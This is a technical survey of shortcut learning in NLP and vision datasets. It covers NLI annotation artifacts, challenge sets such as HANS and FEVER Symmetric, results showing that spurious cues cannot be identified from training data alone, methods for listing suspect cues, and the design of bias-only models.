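# Specifying in advance which shortcuts a model should avoid: bias-only models and training without out-of-distribution data

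## The problem: training data alone cannot show which cues will fail

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Much of the training data comes from crowd workers, who receive a premise and write one hypothesis for each label. To save time, workers wrote contradictions by mechanically negating the premise, as He, Zha and Wang note in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), so the word "not" became a good predictor of the label "contradiction". A model can score well on such data just by detecting the word, but it will then wrongly label "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" a contradiction.

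*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the worker's contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". This pair is fine on its own, but across the dataset too many of the sentences with a negation word are labelled as contradictions.

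How uneven the mix is depends on what one counts. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) searched MultiNLI, one of the two standard datasets, for the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Their list omits "not". In their training split of 206,175 pairs, 1,521 entailments contain at least one of the four words. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 11,158 contradictions that do, about seven times as many. Another 57,498 contradictions contain none of the words, so the cue helps with only about one contradiction in six.

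Relying on negation words still hurts accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model and the usual baseline in this literature. Its accuracy was 82.5% on average but only 65.7% on the worst-scoring of the six groups formed by label and negation (the worst-group accuracy). The gap persists in recent work. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 62.1% for an ordinarily trained BERT and 71.3% for the related model RoBERTa. The hardest group there, neutral pairs with a negation word, has only 87 test examples, so a single pair changes the score by over a percentage point.

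### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

From here on, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that nobody expects to predict it in use. Many papers call it a dataset bias or a spurious cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for the decision rule that exploits the cue, but the difference rarely matters. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training set, usually through a random split of one collection. In out-of-distribution data, the relation between cues and labels differs from that in the training set. A challenge set is a test set designed to make models that rely on a particular shortcut fail.

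A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows why in-distribution tests do not help. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. Classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location therefore works on both the training set and any random split of it. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. A convolutional network trained on the same data could not have learned that shortcut, because its architecture makes it respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears.

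Two NLI datasets supply most of the training data in this field. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers saw a photo's caption without the photo and wrote one caption that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, which used the same method and has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

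MNLI has a "matched" test set, from the five genres that also have training data, and a "mismatched" one from five other genres (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017). The mismatched set is hardly an out-of-distribution test for the shortcuts at issue, because crowd workers wrote its hypotheses under the same instructions, and the cues mostly carried over. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

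*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set for MNLI models. It tests whether a model predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". HANS also tests two narrower versions of this shortcut, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete phrase or clause of it. Each of the three has 10,000 examples generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer on half of them. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so chance is 50%. The four models tested were nearly always right where the shortcut works, but their accuracy was mostly under 10% where it fails.

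MNLI's training data contains little evidence against the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can learn a negation rule to handle them and still keep the overlap rule.

The remaining test sets come from other tasks. FEVER is a fact-verification dataset where a model must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that a model could reach 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, against a baseline of 33.3%. To build a new test set, FEVER Symmetric, they took 239 original claim-evidence pairs and wrote a new claim and new evidence for each, stating a contrary fact. They then paired both claims with both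 pieces of evidence, which gave 956 pairs. Each sentence appears once in a supporting pair and once in a refuting pair, so a model that sees only the claim can get no more than 50% right. The leading system of the time fell from 81.8% on the original data to 58.7% on FEVER Symmetric.

VQA-CP tests visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, pooled existing data, grouped the questions by their opening words and their answer, and assigned each group to either training or test. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. On the second version, VQA-CP v2, one widely used model scored 25.0%, compared with 52.0% on the ordinary split. The benchmark has no development set with a similar shift, which makes tuning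 difficult.

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and models trained on it tend to pick answers near words from the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang created Adversarial SQuAD by adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

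### A formal statement

He and colleagues turn the "not" example into a definition. They split each input x into two parts. The part b(x) holds cues that happen to predict the label y in the training data, such as particular word choices. The part g(x) holds what truly goes with the label, which in NLI is the meaning of the two sentences. Given the label, they assume, the two parts are independent. The training distribution P then factors as

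p(x, y) = p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)) · p(b(x)).

The first factor is the same in P and the test distribution Q: p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y). The cues may also be equally frequent in both, so that p(b(x)) = q(b(x)). But the middle factor differs: p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)). For example, "not" is as common in Q as in P, but it is no longer associated with contradiction.

Under this definition, the problem is the relation between the word and the label. Deleting the word does not fix it, because removing "not" from a sentence changes the sentence's meaning. This also makes the independence assumption somewhat questionable, since a sentence's meaning depends on its words.

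The factorisation also explains why ordinary training picks up the cue. For a given input, p(y | x) is proportional to p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)), so the best predictor on P multiplies the evidence from meaning by the evidence from the cue. Unless the meaning alone settles the label, a model that ignored "not" would do worse on in-distribution tests. The best predictor on Q keeps the first factor but replaces the second with q(y | b(x)). A sample from P, however large, gives no information about q(y | b(x)) and does not show which parts of x belong in b(x).

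P alone gives no grounds for expecting a model to do well on Q. He and colleagues go further and conclude that "without additional information, achieving good performance on Q is impossible". Taken literally, this is a bit too strong, because a model might do well on Q by luck, or because its architecture happens to favour the right cue, as the convolutional network's did with the stars and moons.

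In another experiment, they put the name of a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis. In training, the label was correct in a fixed share of examples and random in the rest; at test time it was always random. Ordinary models handled a weakly reliable cue, but lost about 20 points when it was reliable in 90% of training examples. At the extreme of 100%, every method, including their own, did no better than chance at test time, because no training example had a cue that conflicted with its meaning.

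### Two worlds with the same training data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that even a decent supply of counterexamples is not enough to reveal which cue is the shortcut. Their example has a binary label Y and two binary features, X1 and X2. The data come from two environments, or settings that differ in how the features relate to the label. The learner sees the pooled data without knowing which environment each example came from.

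In world A, X1 is the stable feature. It matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, while how often X2 matches the label varies between environments. In world B, the two features swap roles.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | X1 | X2 |
| X1 matches Y (environment 1, environment 2) | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| X2 matches Y (environment 1, environment 2) | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |
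| Pooled training data: both match Y | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Pooled training data: only X1 matches | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Pooled training data: only X2 matches | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Pooled training data: neither matches | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Accuracy of following X1 in a new environment | 75% | 10% |
| Accuracy of following X2 in a new environment | 10% | 85% |

The last two rows assume a new environment in which the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time, the value Lin and colleagues use in their tests.

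The pooled rows are identical in both worlds, and each world contains many counterexamples to each feature. Ordinary training follows X2, which is right 85% of the time in the pooled data. This works in world B but fails badly in world A. A learner that distrusts the stronger cue fails in world B instead. Tossing a coin whenever the features disagree gives 42.5% accuracy in world A and 47.5% in world B, which is worse than guessing on every example. More data of the same kind would only give more precise estimates of the same four percentages.

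Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise with images of handwritten digits. In one dataset, the digit's shape is the stable feature and its colour the unstable one; in the other, the roles are swapped. Ordinary training scored 14.5% on the first test set and 80.1% on the second. EIIL, a method that guesses the environments from the errors of an ordinarily trained model, scored 67.2% and 17.8%. It relied on shape in both datasets, which helped in the first but hurt in the second, where shape is unstable. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features whose relation to the label holds across environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%, but only because the experimenters told it which environment each example came from.

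They also prove a general version. Under a mild condition, for any process that generates a joint distribution of inputs and labels, there is a second process that generates exactly the same distribution but in which some feature that is unstable in the first is stable.

People know that colour doesn't define a digit because they know what digits are, and no collection of images and labels contains that knowledge. The theorem, however, covers every conceivable process for generating data, while real datasets come from a much narrower set. It therefore rules out a guarantee that methods without side information will work, but doesn't show that they usually fail. Lin and colleagues accept that several of these methods work well where their built-in assumptions hold, but object that papers leave those assumptions unstated. The theorem is still the usual reference for the claim that identifying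 shortcuts without side information is impossible in general, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites it for this.

### Where the missing knowledge can come from

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, assume no access to out-of-distribution data and infer that the designer must know beforehand which kinds of shortcut the model should avoid. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, likewise reason that without examples from the test set, they must rely on a priori knowledge. He et al. (2019) add that such knowledge exists for many tasks; in NLI, for example, word overlap is a known shortcut. All three groups express this knowledge as a bias-only model, a deliberately naive predictor limited to the suspect cues, and use it during training to steer the main model, which runs alone at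 test time.

Other kinds of information could show which cues will fail, when available. Group labels, for example, mark each training example with its value of the suspect cue. Sagawa and colleagues used them to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. Someone still had to identify negation as a suspect cue first, so group labels supplement prior knowledge more than they replace it.

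Using environment labels requires less foresight. In world A, anyone who can separate the two environments sees X1 hold at 75% while X2 moves from 80% to 90%, which shows that X2 is the unstable cue. When the labels are missing, a side variable such as time or place can sometimes replace them, as Lin and colleagues propose. In classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out as the test region, ordinary training scored 58.3%, while their method scored 66.1% using latitude and longitude but only 62.5% using climate variables. They attribute the lower score to climate carrying its own information about land cover, which violates the method's requirement that the side variable add no information about the label once the stable features are known.

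Alavi uses edits that change a suspected shortcut but not the correct label, such as putting a new background behind the same bird. The knowledge of which cues to avoid comes from choosing the edits and checking that each one preserved the label.

Some data from the target distribution would be the most direct help. Clark and colleagues say that a developer can easily solve HANS and Adversarial SQuAD by generating training examples that resemble the test. A developer with only inputs and labels from a single source has none of these aids and can only list suspect cues before the model has failed anywhere. The rest of this report considers that case.

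## How likely shortcuts are found before any test data exists

A developer can list suspect cues using six sources: knowledge of how people made the data, models that see only part of the input, word counts, a model's errors, the internals of a trained model, and suggestions from another model. None of these strictly requires out-of-distribution data. They reveal cues that predict the label in the available data, or that a model responds to. A person still has to judge whether such a cue will stop predicting the label elsewhere.

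### How people made the data

The easiest place to look for likely shortcuts is the instructions that crowd workers received. SNLI's guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three example answers: "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues found the same patterns throughout the dataset. Entailed hypotheses replace specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones add a purpose or a cause.

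Annotators working in haste also leave patterns in the data. They can easily write an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise, and 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Entailed hypotheses also tend to be short, with 60% having seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine.

Generating hypotheses automatically can also introduce shortcuts. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) examined FN+, a dataset whose makers produced hypotheses by replacing a word of the premise. Bad replacements gave non-entailed sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Among hypotheses that a model labelled correctly without seeing the premise, only 20% of 50 non-entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 entailed ones.

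Both groups found a cue in the data first, then inferred the habit behind it. Someone who read the SNLI guidelines beforehand might have guessed that "outdoors" would be a cue, but would have been unlikely to guess "cat". That word signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Knowing how the data was collected suggests a few plausible cues but doesn't show how strong each one is.

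### Models that see only part of the input

A partial-input model gets only part of each example, such as the hypothesis without the premise. The developer chooses which part to keep, removes the rest from the training and test sets, trains a new model from scratch and tests it. The test set can come from the same source as the training set. If the model beats the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, the part it was given contains a cue to the label.

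Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, to predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline. Poliak and colleagues ran a neural version of this hypothesis-only test on ten datasets.

| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
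| MNLI (matched development set) | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
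| FN+ | Converted from another task | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gap is widest for SNLI and large for both datasets with worker-written hypotheses. But it is also large for SPR, where the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that saw both sentences.

The method also applies to other tasks with several inputs. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that was given only the question and scored 91% on one task of the bAbI collection, compared with 93% for the best ordinary model.

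Testing a partial-input model gives a single number, which does not identify the cue the model uses, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. This matters less to a developer who plans to use that model as the bias-only model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still does this, using a pretrained model that reads only the hypothesis.

### What a low partial-input score leaves open

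A low score from a partial-input model may only mean that the model was weak. On MNLI, a large pretrained model later reached 61.7% from the hypothesis alone, about eight points higher than fastText had.

A deeper problem is that some cues are visible only when both parts are present. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI to show this. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the pair gave away the label:

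| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only model can exploit the code. But a model that sees both sentences can use it to reach 100% accuracy without understanding either sentence.

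In an example with real data, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and with the extra word "camera" the model correctly answered "contradiction". They call this an artefact because the word looks useless to a human, which is debatable, since people facing a camera usually smile. Their point that hypothesis-only models can miss shortcuts doesn't depend on this example, because word overlap, the best-known shortcut in NLI, is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, which no hypothesis-only model can detect.

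### What a high partial-input score leaves open

A high score from only part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that a model with the full input relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues thought such models do. They split SNLI's test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. Three ordinary models scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second, but the second group may simply be harder.

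Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested reliance more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, which describes a girl walking an ox in a green field. The new premise puts her on the ox in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

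Srikanth and Rudinger report that a full-input RoBERTa was consistently right on more than 70% of the edited examples, though their results show only 42% accuracy when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Averaged over the six kinds of label change, accuracy was 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. So the model clearly uses the premise, but the hypothesis may still bias it towards the old label. Some of the drop could also come from the hand-written premises being unusual.

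*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates the idea. It takes pairs that a model labels entailment or contradiction, replaces the premise with a random one, which nearly always makes the correct answer "neutral", and counts how often the model changes its answer. Models trained on MNLI did so in 47% to 82% of cases. The figure was at least 97% on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, and above 97% on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions. Question-only models also score well on SQuAD 2.0, so a high partial-input score is a poor guide to whether full models ignore the rest of the input.

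A model that relies entirely on word overlap would still pass the test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because its captions are so alike that a random premise made "neutral" the correct label in only 70% of the pairs they checked. Their results therefore don't directly contradict those of Srikanth and Rudinger.

Recent work still distinguishes between a cue existing in the data and a model using it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does so for models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, and tests for use by moving one cue while leaving the error in place. A cue's existence is already a reason to include it in a list of suspected shortcuts, because it is available to any model trained on the data.

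### Counting words against labels

Word statistics name the cues that a partial-input score leaves unnamed. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

It is zero if the word gives no information about the label and positive if the two occur together more often than chance predicts.

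In Poliak and colleagues' counts for SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" occurs 108 times, about 95 of them (88%) in contradictions. The three labels are almost equally common, so by chance about 36 would be in contradictions. The ratio of 95 to 36 is 2.64, and its base-2 logarithm, 1.40, is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "sleeping" and the contradiction label.

Rare words cause trouble. "Opposing" occurs five times, always in entailments, and gets a PMI of 1.58, higher than "sleeping", although five cases can hardly matter to a model. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. Adding 100 to each of the word-label counts above gives the last column:

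| Word | Label | Count with label | Total count | PMI, raw | PMI, 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 95 | 108 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 52 | 52 | 1.58 | 0.37 |
| opposing | entailment | 5 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.05 |

The correction ranks "sleeping" first and almost entirely removes "opposing". But none of SNLI's five strongest contradiction words occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions, and the maximum in MNLI is 7.6%. Gururangan and colleagues infer that workers used many different tricks, so a short list of words would cover little of the problem.

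In *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, Huang and Zhu (2021) extended the counting to typos, named entities, tense, negation, sentiment and word overlap. For each feature, they selected the examples that had it, scored it by how uneven their labels were, and lowered the score if the unevenness differed between the training and test sets. In MNLI, the top five cues were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything". In RACE, a set of exam questions, they were "above", "b", "c", "probably" and "may". The first three presumably come from answer options that refer to other options, a cue few people would have guessed.

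Many weak cues can add up to a strong shortcut that a top-five list misses but a partial-input model detects. In SWAG, a dataset about choosing the right ending for a description, none of the top cues was especially strong, yet models did well from the endings alone. Huang and Zhu found more cues in SWAG than in the other nine datasets combined. Counting is also limited to features that someone has thought to define.

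### Errors and stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sampled 100 MNLI development examples that a leading model got wrong and sorted them by apparent cause. Word overlap accounted for 29%, negation words for 13% and missing real-world knowledge for 12%. They found no obvious cause for 26%.

A tally of features in a model's mistakes, such as word overlap, can suggest possible shortcuts but can't show that they caused the mistakes, because the examples the model got right may contain just as much word overlap. The tally also can't reveal a shortcut that never leads to a mistake in the available data.

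Naik and colleagues then turned their categories into stress tests, which alter existing examples automatically. One test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which lowers the proportion of its words shared with the premise but leaves the label unchanged. Another adds "and false is not true", which also introduces a negation word. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2% with the first phrase and to 39.5% with the second, so most of the drop occurred without any negation. Across the six models they tested, the phrase with "not" lowered accuracy by only 3 to 10 points more than the phrase without it. The second test alone would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of negation.

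McCoy and colleagues started from a hypothesis instead. One of their two reasons for suspecting word overlap before they built HANS was that MNLI contains few counterexamples. Pairs that support or contradict the word-overlap rule together make up just 0.6% of the training data, so they barely affect accuracy on an ordinary test set.

The other reason was the design of the models. A model that ignores word order seemed likely to use the general word-overlap rule. One that reads words in sequence seemed likely to use the version about unbroken stretches, and one that uses parse trees seemed likely to use the version about complete phrases. These predictions were only partly right, since all four models failed on all three kinds of example.

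The failures were also uneven. BERT correctly recognized 39% of the time that a sentence like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", but it was never right when the subject and object had swapped places. "Word overlap" therefore only roughly describes what the model had learned, and a bias-only model based on word overlap may not match it closely.

Many of the biases that later papers call "known" became known through tests like these. He and colleagues describe the weaknesses of NLI models as "exposed by several recent challenge datasets". One of their bias-only models uses features taken from Naik and colleagues' error analysis: shared and unshared words, the presence of "not" or "n't", and the difference in length. This knowledge came before training, but after other models had already failed. Success on the same challenge sets is therefore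 weaker evidence that a developer could have named the cues in advance, especially if the bias-only model was tailored to the test. Developers working on a new task have fewer earlier findings to draw on. Even in reading comprehension, a well-studied field, Ho and colleagues complain of a lack of public challenge sets.

### Looking inside a trained model

Suspect cues in images usually can't be found by counting words, as they can in text. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) look for them in the last layer of an image classifier before its output. Each unit in that layer, which they call a neural feature, responds to some visual pattern. They use a network trained on images altered to fool it, because this training makes its features easier for people to interpret.

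Researchers automatically selected the five features that contributed most to the class score for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. People then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly, with heatmaps of the relevant region, and decided whether the pattern was part of the object. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes. Examples include rippling water for otters and human hands for rhinoceros beetles.

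The same features can rank the images of a class by how strongly they show the suspect cues. If S(c) is the set of features that people marked as spurious for class c, the spuriosity of image x is

(1 / |S(c)|) · Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ, summed over the features i in S(c).

Here rᵢ(x) is the response of feature i to the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. An otter in water gets a higher score than an otter on land. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking, and all 89 models they tested did worse on the low-spuriosity images. This comparison reveals reliance on the cue without any out-of-distribution data, provided that the collection contains some otters on land.

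The method also works on a new dataset without training a new network. Refitting only the final layer on photos of faces revealed a suit and tie as a cue for "male" and the colour pink as a cue for "female". The method misses features outside the top five, cues this network did not learn, and patterns people cannot recognise in a picture.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last of these gaps with a test called OSCAR. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, for instance, although clinicians generally can't say how. OSCAR compares three models: the suspect model, one trained for the same task on data in which the suspect attribute is balanced across the labels, and one trained to predict the attribute itself. For each model, it ranks the image regions by their importance to the prediction. It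 then regresses the suspect model's and the attribute model's rankings on the balanced model's ranking and correlates the residuals. This partial correlation measures how closely the suspect model's ranking resembles the attribute model's in ways that the balanced model's ranking does not explain.

In the main image experiments, the suspect model was trained on 10,000 images, only 50 of which went against the association between attribute and label. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across face photos, chest X-rays and brain scans. As Achara and colleagues added counterexamples, the correlations fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces.

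A simpler check, testing whether gender can be read from a model's internal features, would have been misleading because a model can represent an attribute without using it for the task. Gender was almost as easy to read from the features of the balanced face model as from those of the biased one (0.972 against 0.982, where 0.5 is chance), though the balanced model did much better on its worst group.

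OSCAR needs attribute labels, roughly aligned images and enough counterexamples to train the balanced model. It therefore tests a shortcut that someone already suspects and shows which image regions are involved, but does not identify other possible shortcuts.

### Suggestions from language and vision-language models

The newest approach uses a language model to guess the shortcuts. *UNMASK* shows the model small batches of training texts without their labels and asks for recurring surface patterns that the task does not logically require. For each pattern, the model returns a description, a category, a short justification and a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text. To check the suggestion, a program can use the test to count how often the pattern occurs with each label. A second language model then edits texts to test whether a classifier's answer depends on the pattern.

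Unlike word counts, this method does not require anyone to define the features beforehand. But the pattern has to be simple enough to write as a test, and the language model has to notice it in a small batch. Feng and colleagues observe that artefacts are visible only across a whole dataset, so people reading single examples miss them. Small batches may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

For images, *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, without needing labels or a defined task. For the query "person" on a set of face photos, it found 20 attributes that were over- or under-represented by more than 5% in at least one model. Of the 15 associations that could be compared on a second set of photos, 14 were in the same direction, which is good evidence that they come from the models and not just from one photo collection.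 To tell whether an association could be a shortcut for a particular task, the developer still has to check whether the attribute, such as "smiling", predicts the label in the training data.

### Deciding which cues will fail

The same cue can be legitimate for one label and suspect for another. In the ImageNet study, one feature responds to flowers, and the annotators accepted it for the class "daisy" but marked it as spurious for "monarch butterfly". They accepted about seven of every eight cues that the network relied on, so a list of every predictive cue would have contained mostly legitimate ones.

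Shortcuts are no easier to identify in text, and researchers disagree about which predictive cues count as illegitimate. In SPR, a hypothesis-only model correctly predicts that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. The model has learned something about the world, which Poliak and colleagues consider a different kind of bias from a quirk of data collection. In SNLI, "animal" is a cue for entailment partly because workers copied the guidelines and partly because dogs are animals.

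Because training data alone can't be used to determine which cues will fail, He and colleagues rely on the rule of thumb that an NLI model should not do well on insufficient input, and that if it does, dataset bias is the likely reason. They add that the insufficient input may still contain useful information and may not capture every bias.

Feng and colleagues doubt that any list of shortcuts could be complete. Each partial-input model tests one guess about which shortcut a model might use, and someone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based system that solves the task.

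## How a bias-only model is built

After choosing a suspect cue, the developer turns it into a predictor. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues define a bias-only model as a function that takes the suspect features b(x) of an example x and returns a score for each label. It learns from the same examples and labels as the main model, with the standard cross-entropy loss. Its ideal output is p(y | b(x)), the frequency of each label y among training examples with that cue. During training, these probabilities show how well the cue alone predicts each label.

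A bias-only model should predict as well as the cue allows and no better. If it is too weak, the main model still gains from learning the rest of the shortcut. If the bias-only model also picks up real evidence, training steers the main model away from that evidence too.

### Hiding input, choosing features or limiting the architecture

The easiest way to confine a model to a bias is to hide part of the input, as in a partial-input test. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give the model the claim without the evidence for FEVER, and the hypothesis without the premise for SNLI and MNLI. For visual question answering, Clark and colleagues give the model only the question's type, which is one of 65 categories such as "What color is", and hide the image and the rest of the question. The model can therefore learn only the usual answer for each type.

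For a cue that relates two parts of the input, such as word overlap, the developer computes a few hand-made features and gives the bias-only model nothing else.

A third option is to give the whole input to an architecture too simple for the task. This suits cues that are hard to write down as features, such as the texture of an image. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) uses BagNet18, an image classifier whose units each respond only to a small patch of the picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a network with such a small receptive field has to rely on local cues like texture, while a main model with a large receptive field can also use global cues. This doesn't fully restrict the simpler network to texture, because a small patch can also show part of the object, such as a beak. In text, a model that adds up word vectors is similarly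 limited, since the sum loses the word order.

| Test set | What the bias-only model receives | Built by |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | Question type | Clark and colleagues |
| HANS | Five measures of word overlap and word distance | Clark and colleagues |
| HANS | Overlap measures, whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree, and similarities between BERT's word representations | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
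| Adversarial SQuAD | A TF-IDF score for each sentence | Clark and colleagues |
| TriviaQA-CP | Named-entity tags | Clark and colleagues |
| FEVER Symmetric | The claim | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| SNLI and MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | The hypothesis | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |

TF-IDF measures how many words a sentence shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. In the SQuAD model, every word in a sentence gets the same score, so the model can select a sentence but cannot locate the answer within it.

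TriviaQA-CP is a reading-comprehension dataset made by Clark and colleagues. They removed all questions about people, or all questions about places, from the training data and tested on only the removed questions. A model trained without questions about people can learn that the answer is never a person. The bias-only model gets only the tags that a standard program assigns to names in the passage, such as "person" or "location". Words without a tag receive the average score of the tagged words, so the bias-only model can prefer one kind of name to another but can't prefer names in general to other words.

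Some of these designs depend on knowledge of the test set. Clark and colleagues built a second bias-only model for SQuAD that leaves pronouns and numbers out of the TF-IDF score, because the misleading sentences in Adversarial SQuAD never share those with the question. On the main version of that test, a product of experts (which multiplies the main model's probabilities by the bias-only model's) raised the F1 score from 42.5 to 44.4 with the plain bias-only model and to 47.2 with the filtered one. A developer who had never seen the test would have had no reason to filter, so the smaller gain is the fairer estimate.

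The parse-tree feature likewise copies the definition of one of the three rules that HANS tests. It may not have been necessary, since Clark and colleagues left it out and their product of experts still raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed examples for that rule from 22% to 69%, although accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 99% to 71%. Their model's overall HANS accuracy (67.9%) was also about the same as that of the product-of-experts model that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained with the feature (66.3%). This could be because every complete phrase of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, which the simpler features already detect.

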